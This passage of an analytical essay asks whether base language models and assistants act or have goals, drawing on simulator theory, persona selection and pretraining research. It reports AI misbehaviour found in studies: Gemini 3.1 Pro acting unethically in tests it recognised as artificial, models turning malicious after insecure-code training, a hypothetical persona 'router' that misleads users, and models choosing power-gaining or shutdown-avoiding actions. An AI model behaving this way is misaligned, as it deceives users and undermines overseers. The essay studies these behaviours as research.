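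The neuroscientist Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues, whom the paper discusses, see a deeper difference. They argue that living things learn what the world is like by acting in it for their own purposes, and that this is why things matter to them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a tighter feedback loop may remove most of the difference. This is more convincing for the assistants of 2026, which have learned partly from the results of their own actions, than for base models, which have not.

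A base model generating text already has one kind of fast loop, because each token it produces immediately becomes input. But nothing in this loop acts to reduce prediction error. The weights are fixed, and at a temperature of 1 the sampler draws tokens without regard to whether they make later text easier to predict. If base models did act to reduce their own errors, their text should become more predictable as they write, but Cao and colleagues found that entropy rises over the length of a passage. Entropy does fall at low temperatures, but only because the operator has changed the sampler.

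Active inference has its own version of the problem with f(q) = q. Critics ask why living things, if they try to avoid surprise, don't find a dark, silent room and stay there. The usual answer is that an animal cannot give up some expectations, such as being warm and fed, and the dark room would soon violate them. In text generation, the equivalent of the dark room is endless repetition of one word. A base model has no expectation about itself that it would have to defend. It can predict that a hungry character will search for food, but if the story turns out differently, its predictions change to match.

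### Language models as self-predictors

*A case for LLMs as self predictors*, a July 2026 post, uses a similar idea to define actions and goals. An action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because the predictor has learned that believing it leads to grabbing the glass. A goal is a belief that is probable under the predictor's own model and depends on the predictor's actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal, but "The sun will rise" isn't because it doesn't depend on the predictor, and "I will freeze" isn't because it is improbable.

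These definitions don't require wants or rewards, which is an advantage if language models have neither. But they seem too broad. The insomniac is more likely to lie awake if he believes he will, and his tiredness the next day is both probable and dependent on that belief. By these definitions, he would be lying awake on purpose, in order to be tired. An appendix to the post limits actions to the smallest set of beliefs that carries all the predictor's information about its "actuator", the part that turns beliefs into behaviour. This distinguishes grabbing the glass from being hydrated. It would exclude the insomniac only if lying awake is not something his actuator does, and the post doesn't specify what the actuator is.

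The author acknowledges that the post's definition of a goal cannot yet handle long-term goals. A young athlete may work for years towards an Olympic medal that she does not expect to win, so the medal is not her goal under this definition. The author suggests that a strong built-in bias towards the belief "I will win" could make her other beliefs adjust to fit it, such as those about diet and training. That would bring something very like a desire back into the account.

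The main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognised that a test was artificial and, in about a quarter of those cases, behaved unethically anyway. It misbehaved more when it took the test for a puzzle and less when it suspected a trap. The post takes the misbehaviour as a sign that the model has no stable preference and continues whichever story seems most coherent, but a model with a single stable aim, such as giving the testers what they seem to want, might behave the same way.

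A self-predictor should also be good at predicting itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with twelve model configurations and nine sets of behavioural tests, including one that measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They asked each model how it would behave in different situations, then calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the behaviour exactly, and 0 that they did not track it at all.

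| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's own forecast, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its forecast for AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model's own forecast, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its forecast for AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
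| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

So asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Larger models were not detectably better at this. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the trained model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training. The ferry company has the same problem when each new announcement changes the number of sell-outs.

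These results are evidence against the post's prediction that such systems will develop accurate models of themselves. They are weaker evidence against the idea that outputs are self-fulfilling beliefs, because each model made its forecast in one context and took the test in another, so the forecast could not influence its behavior on the test. A better experiment would keep the forecast in the context and check whether a model gives in less often after saying that it never gives in.

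The post accepts that a pure simulator does not act on the world, and it does not claim that base models are self-predictors. It says that post-training and the surrounding software turn simulators into something more like agents. Giving "dock" a higher probability makes the word more likely to appear, but the post's definition of action also requires the predictor to have learned this connection and to represent it in its own model of the world. A base model would not meet this definition, because in classical pretraining there was no such connection to learn.

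## Whether the model acts or the characters it writes

When a base model writes a story about a captain who steals a ferry, the captain has a goal and takes steps towards it, such as lying to the harbour master and starting the engine. The network only computes probabilities, and the sampling loop only appends tokens. Some writers therefore conclude that "Does the model act?" is the wrong question, because only the characters could be said to act.

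In 2020, soon after the release of GPT-3, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote that it did not look much like an agent to him, since it seemed to have no goals beyond completing text. He compared it to "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents", or an engine that drives them, and thought that perhaps we should assess those agents instead. His essay appeared in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, a collection of short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. Amanda Askell gave an example in the same collection. GPT-3 praises science if the prompt introduces the speaker as Sarah, who likes science, but criticizes it if the speaker is Bob, who thinks science is nonsense.

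### Simulator and simulacrum

In 2022 janus developed Chalmers's remark into a general account. A simulator is a rule that takes the text so far and gives probabilities for what comes next. A simulacrum is anything that appears in the text when a program applies the rule repeatedly. The simulacra that matter here are characters. On this account, the model is like the laws of physics, and the characters are like the people and animals whose movements obey those laws.

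A wrong answer from one character does not show that the network could not produce the right answer for another, although people often assume it does. The laws of physics govern every movement of a student's pen in an exam, but one student's failure does not show that those laws prevent another student from passing.

janus also proposed the prediction orthogonality thesis. An older thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If it is possible in principle to predict such agents, then a model trained to predict can portray an agent with any goal. It can also portray any degree of skill up to the limit of its own ability. There is no lower limit, because a good predictor can predict bad players, as Anna did when she typed the grandmaster's blunders.

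A lower loss therefore need not make a model's characters any better at getting what they want. If a ferry captain ignores a storm warning early in a story, the ferry will probably sink, because stories tend to go that way. A model that predicts well will tend to predict the sinking, whereas a network that shared the captain's goal would favour calm weather.

The thesis is about what a predictor can portray, so it does not rule out a predictor with a goal of its own. To rule that out, janus relied on the separate argument that training gives a model no incentive to control its prompts.

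### Inferring an author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) offers evidence about how characters arise inside a network. It claims that networks, while predicting the next word, sometimes form a rough representation of what the writer believes, wants and intends, and that this representation affects the generated text much as the writer's state of mind would.

To demonstrate this, Andreas generated an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes the statements in set A, another believes those in set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements by a single author and does not mention the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and had it write new ones. Of these, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author, and 36% fitted only an author who believes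 everything.

A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token could identify the author's type 98% of the time. That is about the best possible accuracy if each statement is one token and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. One in 16 of the authors who believe everything, or about 2% of all authors (1/3 × 1/16), will happen to take their first five statements from a single set, and any reader would misjudge them. Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, and the network produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

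Andreas denies that this network as a whole is an agent trying to communicate, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. It has no view on whether a disputed statement is true, although each author it imitates may have one.

Something similar happens in larger models. Andreas discusses a test of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no information about the questions, so some of the wrong answers came from the kind of speaker the model was portraying and not from gaps in what it had learned.

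### Role play

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) recommend describing chatbots as playing parts. They intend this mainly for base models given a prompt that sets up a dialogue. The model is more like an improviser whose character takes shape during the scene than an actor who has studied a role in advance, because it does not settle on one character beforehand.

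They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and answers yes or no until someone guesses it. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object may only be giving answers that fit the earlier ones. Suppose four equally likely objects still fit after ten answers. If the user asks the chatbot to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the second reply will name a different object three times in four. A person who had thought of an object at the start would name the same one every time.

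The same approach can also test what a character believes. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. If it repeatedly names France as champions, it is portraying someone with an honest but outdated belief. If its answers vary between attempts, it is making them up. A model playing a dishonest car dealer would show a third pattern, misleading one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knew.

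Shanahan and colleagues attribute no agency to the simulator, their term for the base model together with the sampling loop. They think a chatbot does act, but not for itself. They add that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after fine-tuning.

### Testing the physics comparison

The comparison explains how one text can contain several agents with opposite aims. The same weights produce both the captain, who wants to leave, and the harbour master, who wants to stop him. On this account, the adaptation revealed by the harbour master's log belongs to the supposed writer.

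But these agents are fragile. Barandiaran and Almendros require an agent to work constantly to keep itself going, as a bacterium does. The captain may fight for his life in the story, but he does nothing to keep himself in the text. If the sampler draws a chapter break, the next page may be about someone else.

Characters can also lack a definite state at each moment, which every person governed by the laws of physics has. When a chatbot plays twenty questions, there may be no fact about which object it "has in mind". Sometimes the model does settle on something in advance, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represented the rhyme "rabbit" before it began the line. Any hidden intention a character has must exist in such computations or in the text.

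A more serious difference is where the knowledge is stored. A student's knowledge of chemistry is in their brain, which is part of the physical state, not the laws. In generation, the state is only the text. A prompt such as "A chemist explains how soap works" contains almost no chemistry, so the weights have to supply it. janus acknowledges that the comparison doesn't carry over simply here. If a character's beliefs and skills come largely from the weights, then saying that the character acts and the model doesn't separates them even though they share most of their machinery.

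A character's words can also have effects outside the text. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user who had sent real money to a swindler would take little comfort in learning that the swindler was only a role. They find the distinction between playing an agent and being one "a little moot" once a chatbot can send emails or use a bank account. The distinction makes no difference to the harm, but, as the glacier example showed, something can have effects without acting.

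Feedback from tools matters more. Suppose a program passes the captain's orders to a real ferry and adds the results to the context. If the engine fails, the captain may try the spare key, and an onlooker could predict this from the captain's goal. The character then responds to the effects of its actions, which many accounts of agency require. But it tries only as hard as such a captain would in text of this kind. If the story so far suggests a bungled theft, the model will give a high probability to the captain bungling it, even if its weights contain all the knowledge needed to start the engine.

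### Predicting a person and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objects that GPT models are predictors, not imitators or simulators, and that predicting a person is different from being one, and harder. A person can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A model that processes text from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting their text requires working out which mistake a particular writer will make at a particular point. A writer may have spent days on a paragraph that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each.

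Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone so well that she can perform that person's errors, though she need not be as prone to error herself. So a character's abilities are a poor guide to the network's, and the network may make its predictions by methods quite unlike the character's thinking. A sentence about a character, such as "The captain believes the harbour is empty", may describe the text well without describing how the network produced it.

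One reply is that we can infer little about a system from the difficulty of a task it performs imperfectly. Suppose two people play rock paper scissors, and each sees the other's move in advance, but in a strong code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a player can win a third of the games without learning anything about codes. A real model may get much of its ability by copying the steps of human reasoning, in which case its methods would resemble the characters' more than Yudkowsky expects. His argument also doesn't make the model an agent, since the model is still only forecasting, however hard the task.

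### One author or many

Greenblatt objects in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* that "simulating a character" suggests a single agent, while a prediction spreads probability over everyone who might have written the text. Greenblatt gave a GPT model the opening of a news report in which the politician John McCain turns up tending bar at a seedy nightclub. The model assigned a probability of about 90% to the text coming from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Even if that probability rose to 100%, the prediction would presumably still be spread over the paper's writers.

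In symbols, with a standing for a possible author,

P(next | context) = Σₐ P(a | context) × P(next | a, context)

Suppose a children's author and a thriller writer are equally likely to have written "The captain opened the hatch and found a". The children's author would write "puppy" next with probability 0.60 and "body" with probability 0.02, and the thriller writer's probabilities are reversed. The model should give each word 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.31, which matches neither writer. If the sampler then draws "puppy", the probability that the text is by the children's author rises to 0.30 / 0.31, or 97%.

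Further draws narrow the range of likely authors in the same way, so a finished text can read as one person's work even though the network never selected an author. Greenblatt's point holds for the network's calculations, but a reader can still find a single consistent agent in the text.

In the discussion of the post, a defender of janus replied that "simulation" had always meant a distribution over possible worlds. Greenblatt agreed that janus meant this but thought most people used the word differently. Hubinger and colleagues chose "predictor" for similar reasons. Another commenter preferred "simulator" because "predictor" leads people to ask whether GPT is an agent that wants a low loss.

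### The persona selection model

The question arises again with AI assistants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to portray many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, people who talk to an AI assistant are talking mostly to this character.

Marks and colleagues cite as evidence an experiment in which models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. They explain that someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more likely. If the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, the same answers are no longer a sign of malice, and the wider effect disappears. *The Assistant Axis* (2026)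 similarly finds that the Assistant blends many character types, and that models can drift away from it during use.

The 2025 essay *the void 1* warns developers against having the Assistant think of itself as a next-token predictor, partly because this self-reference leaves the character undefined. Whatever a predictor writes counts as what a predictor would write, which is the same difficulty as in f(q) = q.

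Marks and colleagues leave open whether any agency lies outside the Assistant. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and behaving in ways that bring about the preferred outcome. On the "operating system" view they describe, only the characters have agency, not the network. On the opposite view, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask.

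A third possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has. Suppose a network can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to answer as Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, which would mislead the user even though neither character lied.

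One of their experiments bears directly on base models. A user's message says that a coin toss will decide between two tasks, with heads for a harmless question about dice and tails for a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model has to continue the user's message from just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

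A fair coin has no such bias, so the assistant's probabilities differ from a good forecast by favoring an outcome it prefers. Such evidence would support attributing a want to a model, and the base model did not show it. But it doesn't settle where the assistant's preference lies. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, the Assistant's traits may have affected how the network portrays the user, or the network may have learned to expect stories that go the way the Assistant would like.

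Marks and colleagues give two reasons why all the agency might belong to characters. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the network already has, and adapting an existing character is probably easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But networks that start from random weights have learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning, without any characters to draw on. More post-training could therefore add agency that doesn't belong to a character.

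### Does Qwen3-32B predict "Qwen3"?

An April 2026 post, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, tests whether an assistant model is still separate from its character, as a predictor would be. Qwen3-32B is an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If it predicts what "Qwen3" would do, it should reproduce Qwen3's mistakes, even those it could correct. If it is Qwen3, it should use everything it has learned to pursue what Qwen3 cares about, such as being honest and harmless.

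1. The researchers generated about 20,000 documents, averaging 1,000 tokens, which state that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false.
2. They trained the model on these, mixed with twice as many ordinary web documents.
3. They asked it 16 questions, four times each. Half were about what Qwen3 believes and half were about the fact itself.
4. They repeated this with five system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation). One told the model that it was Qwen3, a longer one did the same in detail, one told it that it was Claude, one asked it to role-play Qwen3, and in the last case there was no system prompt.
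5. Another language model scored how strongly each answer expressed the belief.

The Claude prompt is a control. If the training had simply made the model treat the falsehood as true, the model would repeat it under any name.

One harmless false belief was that the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase works without lipoic acid. After training, the model attributed this belief to Qwen3 under every prompt. It stated the falsehood as fact more often when the prompt called it Qwen3, and most often when asked to role-play. In one answer, which the researchers picked for its high score, it cited invented research as support. When prompted as Claude, it answered the same question correctly.

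The effect was much weaker with harmful beliefs. The main example was the false claim that nickel carbonyl, a very poisonous compound, forms only under industrial conditions above 200 °C. It actually forms at room temperature. One exception to the pattern was a harmless belief about haemoglobin, which the model hardly adopted. When the researchers gave the model up to 30,000 tokens of the documents in its context instead of training it on them, it again reported that Qwen3 held the false belief but did not adopt the belief itself.

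In a reverse experiment, the researchers trained the model on events that Qwen3 should not know about, such as Mark Carney's 2025 election win in Canada, and on the statement that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A predictor should then have Qwen3 decline to answer questions about 2025.

| System prompt | Refusals after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Claude | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 5% |
| Qwen3, long version | 6% |
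| Role-play Qwen3 | 17% |

The order fits the predictor hypothesis, but the differences are small. Before training, the model refused 36% to 56% of the time, so learning the facts mattered far more than the name in the prompt.

Even the small effects may instead occur because the model treats "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a part, which post-training teaches it to follow. To test this, the researchers suggest training the identity into the weights and then removing the system prompt. The gap between harmless and harmful beliefs could mean that the model's own values limit how faithfully it portrays Qwen3. But the harmful beliefs may also have been less plausible, and a commenter suggested that post-training suppresses false or dangerous statements whoever is supposed to be speaking.

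The researchers had expected a stronger effect and call the result negative. They conclude that Qwen3-32B behaves to some extent like a predictor but is mostly well described as "just being Qwen3". They assumed, as is usual, that its base model is a predictor, and did not test this. The obvious test is to train the base model on the same documents and let it continue a transcript in which Qwen3 answers questions about nickel carbonyl. If the base model is a pure predictor, it should repeat the dangerous mistake as readily as the harmless one.

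## Training on text the model produced

The argument against base models starts from the premise that the model's inputs in training are fixed beforehand (premise 1), so none of its outputs affects a later input (premise 2). Both premises were easy to accept when people wrote nearly all the training text. But language models now write a good deal of the web, developers use one model's text to train the next, and some methods have a model read its own output before pretraining ends. In each case, the test by intervention is whether changing one of the model's outputs would change anything it later reads in training.

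### Text by earlier models on the web

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million of its pages for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* and estimated that in August 2026 about 24% contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. It was lowest (11.6%) on the sites that other important sites link to most and highest (27.5%) on the least connected sites.

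In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a lower figure: 10% of English-language pages in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since the release of ChatGPT, the share was over a third. They counted the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for the errors of two detectors, which may explain part of the gap. Developers filter the text they collect, so neither figure is the share of AI-written text in any developer's training data.

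Some chatbot habits are spreading with this text. Bestvater and colleagues found that the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" became nearly three times as common between 2023 and 2026 on pages published since ChatGPT's release. A model that learns to predict those pages will give the construction a higher probability, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

Kulveit and colleagues have argued that useful outputs can spread from model to model in the same way:

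1. A model produces an unusually clear explanation of a formula.
2. Its users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blog posts.
3. Those pages become part of the next model's training text.
4. If some calculation inside the next model produces the same explanation, it lowers the loss, so training strengthens it.

People's choices about what to repeat do the work of a reward here, even though every model in the series only learns to predict. Suppose that a model gives explanations A and B with equal probability and that readers republish A twice as often. If the next model learned only from the republished text, the odds of A would double with each generation, as the odds of opening with a diamond did in the three-cards game. Now suppose that only a quarter of the relevant text comes from models, and that people use A and B equally often in the rest. If q is one model's probability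 of giving A, the next model's is

q′ = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2q / (1 + q)

The probability then rises from 0.50 to 0.54 and levels off at about 0.55. Text written by people limits the effect, unless people also begin to prefer A because they learned that preference from a model.

If readers had preferred B, later models would have given B more often. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the series of models and readers together adapts to the effects of its outputs. But the model that learns the explanation is a different system from the one that wrote it. It starts from new random weights, and nothing it outputs during its own training changes the file, so premises 1 and 2 still hold for that training run.

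A defender of the larger system could reply that a spinal reflex also exists because it helped other individuals, the animal's ancestors. But an animal inherits its ancestors' genes, whereas a new model inherits only text, mixed with text by people and by rival companies' models. A clear explanation helps a rival's next model just as much. The explanation survives into the next generation, rather than the model that wrote it. Kulveit and colleagues do not conclude that such a model would want anything.

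Text about AI could have a more specific effect, because a model may use it to predict how an AI assistant behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in their training text about AI. They then asked each model to choose between two actions as an AI assistant, one of which was harmful but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. They had other models write documents about AI systems in the situations that some of these questions described, and these documents made up about 1% of the training tokens for two of the four models.

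| Training text | Harmful choices, questions behind the documents | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Only the good examples affected answers to questions that no document covered. Part of the difference remained after post-training. When also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

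We would expect these results from a predictor, since the documents are evidence about what an AI assistant would do. If models' behaviour also changed what people wrote about AI, each model would help shape the next one's character. The experiment tested only the effect of text on behaviour.

### Text made for pretraining

The nearly 15 million documents in that experiment are synthetic data, which is text that developers generate to train models on. Developers choose such text for its effect on the new model, so it has a purpose that ordinary web pages lack, but that purpose is the developers'. If the new model's output at step 1,000 had been different, the new model would still have been trained on the same documents.

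The same is true when an existing model rewrites training text passage by passage. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had one model read the opening of an unsafe web page and write a safe continuation for a second model to learn from. The rewritten passage depends on the page and on the first model, but not on anything the second model outputs.

Premise 2 would fail if developers tested a half-trained model and generated more documents about whatever it got wrong. A model that answered chemistry questions badly would then train on more chemistry texts. This resembles Byrnes's solar cell example, in which researchers use a system's answer to choose what it trains on next. But the training would still not reward the model for causing those texts to be added, because every update treats the text as given. For training to organise a model around its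 effects, the model's outputs must change its later inputs, and the updates must also reward or penalise those outputs for the results of that change.

### Reasoning and rewards inside pretraining

Methods from 2025 meet both conditions and still use ordinary text. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turned next-token prediction into a task with a reward. The method would work as follows for the ferry sentence.

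1. The program gives the model the context "The ferry left the".
2. The model writes out some reasoning, for instance that the sentence probably needs a place where ships are kept. It generates this one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input.
3. With the reasoning in its context, the model names the next token, say "harbour".
4. The trainer compares the answer with the file and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
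5. After eight attempts, an update makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable, including the tokens of the reasoning.
6. The next context again comes from the file, without the reasoning.

The training file is as fixed as in classical pretraining, but the model's inputs are not. If an engineer replaced a word of the model's reasoning, the model would have a different input when it answered, and the answer might change. The update then adjusts the probability of each word of the reasoning based on the result.

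Dong and colleagues began with a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by training on a stronger model's answers. On the easiest of three sets of tokens from mathematical texts, it predicted the right token 41.6% of the time when it answered directly, but only 3.3% of the time when it reasoned first. After the new training, it was right 45.1% of the time when it reasoned first.

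A reward of 1 or 0 also changes which answer is best. If "harbour" follows a context in 70% of cases and "dock" in 30%, a model would be right 58% of the time if it named the words in those proportions and 70% of the time if it always named "harbour". Unlike the ordinary loss, this reward favours picking the most likely word over expressing uncertainty.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, kept the logarithmic score and designed their method for base models. The model writes a thought c before the true token xₜ, and the reward is

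r(c) = log p(xₜ | context, c) − log p̄(xₜ | context)

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated average of the network's recent weights, which reads the context without a thought. Suppose p̄ gives "harbour" a probability of 0.20. A thought about where ferries dock raises the probability to 0.50 and earns log(0.50/0.20), or 0.92. A thought about shipwrecks lowers it to 0.10 and earns −0.69. The update makes the first thought more probable and the second less so.

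The same network writes the thought and then reads it. The method drops the ordinary loss and updates the network only through the tokens of the thoughts. A thought isn't a forecast of anything in the file, so it can be scored only by its effect on the prediction that follows. Hatamizadeh and colleagues call the thought an action, and they seem to be right by Butlin's standard, since the network learns to produce some of its own inputs because of their effects. A system whose only task is to predict can thus learn to act, by writing thoughts that help it predict a text it cannot change.

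The method worked better than more pretraining on the same text. A base model with 1.7 billion weights averaged 30.3% on a set of mathematics and science tests. Further ordinary pretraining raised this to 30.9%, and the method raised it to 36.0%.

A later paper on reinforcement learning, *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026), objects that ordinary text can continue in many valid ways, so matching the file is an imperfect measure of good reasoning. Under Dong and colleagues' method, sensible reasoning that ends in "port" gets no reward if the file has "harbour". It is also unclear how well these methods work at large scale. *LoopRPT* (2026), a successor to reinforcement pre-training, tested models of only 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and trained them mainly on mathematics.

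Tan and colleagues went further by rewarding text that need not match the file. Their model reads the opening of a document and writes the next 128 tokens, and a stronger model compares this continuation with the original and a rewritten version. Early in training, this judge tends to prefer the original or the rewrite, but later it starts to prefer the model's own text in some cases. In one comparison, a judge preferred the resulting model's text to that of an ordinarily pretrained model up to 86.3% of the time. The method also worked on a network that started from random weights. A model trained this way has had only pretraining, yet its outputs affected its inputs throughout, so the name "base model" no longer guarantees that premise 2 holds.

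### How a whole text rewards its first word

On-policy training more often comes after pretraining. The model writes a complete answer, a person or program scores it, and an update changes the probabilities of all the tokens in it. An early token can become more likely because of something that appears hundreds of tokens later.

Suppose a model can open its answer to a mathematics problem with "First" or "Answer". After "First" it tends to work through the steps and is right 60% of the time, and after "Answer" it guesses and is right 20% of the time. It begins with "First" in only 10% of attempts, so its average reward is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average push on the network's score for an opening token a is

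p(a) × (average reward after a − average reward overall)

This is 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.24) = 0.036 for "First" and 0.9 × (0.20 − 0.24) = −0.036 for "Answer". Training makes "First" more common, although neither word is right or wrong in itself. In pretraining, the push on a token depended only on its probability and on whether it came next in the file. On-policy training with a score for the whole text therefore provides the reward for steering that Oesterheld's example showed pretraining lacks.

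*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using the trained versions' answers to mathematics problems. Given the same preceding text, the two kinds of model differed most at the first two tokens of an answer and largely agreed after that. When the researchers supplied a suitable opening, the Olmo base model did about as well as it would have after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the Qwen base model about as well as after 50. Much of what these models learned from reinforcement learning was therefore how to begin an answer. The base models could already continue well from a good opening, but pretraining had not trained them to choose an opening for that purpose.

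A model also doesn't need much pretraining before reinforcement learning can improve it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early versions of a model with 1 billion weights. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, rewards for correct answers raised its accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs at this stage failed to improve.

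### What reward training does to prediction

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, models trained with human feedback predicted existing text worse than their base models, even after further training on such text. The models might only have been overconfident, meaning that they still ranked words correctly but gave the most likely ones too much probability. Li and colleagues therefore also tested the rankings. They had the models predict the last word of a story passage and counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one.

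| Model | Wrong guesses, base version | Wrong guesses, trained with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 7.62 | 9.99 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 6.18 | 8.64 |

The ranking was worse too, so the models had lost more than their calibration.

Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and looked for repeated passages. In the feedback-trained models, the most common ten-token sequence for each prompt appeared, on average, in 60% of the answers. The base model repeated such sequences far less often, even after the researchers adjusted its sampling so that its wording was about as varied overall. When asked how Python differs from JavaScript, for example, the larger feedback-trained model gave answers that shared several long passages in the same order, with varying text between them. Li and colleagues call these passages anchor spans and suggest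 that they work as an implicit blueprint.

They argue that part of acting is making one's own text predictable. Anyone who writes several hundred words towards a goal has to know roughly what they will write later, because they can't plan if each next step is random. A forecaster of other people's text must instead allow for everything those people might write. A model with limited capacity may therefore get worse at predicting other people's text as its own becomes more predictable.

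Anchor spans are weaker evidence of planning than the experiments in which swapping a network's internal state changed its rhyme. A model might repeat a passage because people rated it highly, without choosing any earlier word to lead up to it. Li and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could predict upcoming tokens more accurately from the feedback-trained model's internal state than from the base model's. But they point out that feedback-trained models write more predictable text, which makes the classifier's task easier.

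Later results suggest that reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of the loss. Bansal and colleagues found that training on worked solutions lowered their model's results on six general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, whereas reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model left them almost unchanged. Assistants like those Li and colleagues studied usually go through supervised training on example answers before reinforcement learning, so the supervised stage may have caused some of the loss. Reinforcement learning also did not always narrow what the model could do. It raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts at a problem would succeed when applied directly, but lowered it when applied after training on worked solutions. These findings don't overturn the earlier result, because Bansal and colleagues measured answers to test questions, and a model can still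 answer those as well as before while its predictions of ordinary text get worse.

### Reward training as conditioning

There is also an argument that reward training does not turn a predictor into a different kind of thing. Developers often add a penalty to the reward, which grows as the model's probabilities drift away from those of the base model. Training then aims to maximise

average reward − β × D(trained model, base model)

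where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible result gives each text x the probability

p*(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here p₀ is the base model, r is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. On this view, the trained model is still a predictor, but it now predicts text given that the text is likely to score well.

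*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates this with a base model that can produce five texts. The first three pass a check and earn a reward of 1. The two middle rows apply the formula with different penalties.

| Model | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 (fails) | Text 5 (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| β = 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
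| β = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Base model, given a pass | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

As the penalty weakens, the result approaches the base model's forecast of texts that pass, in which text 2 remains 2.2 times as likely as text 1. With no penalty, any mixture of the first three texts earns the full reward, including one that always produces text 1. Korbak and colleagues argue that the method succeeds because it stays close to the base model. They point out that training on the reward without the penalty leads to repetitive text, while methods that only match a target distribution work well.

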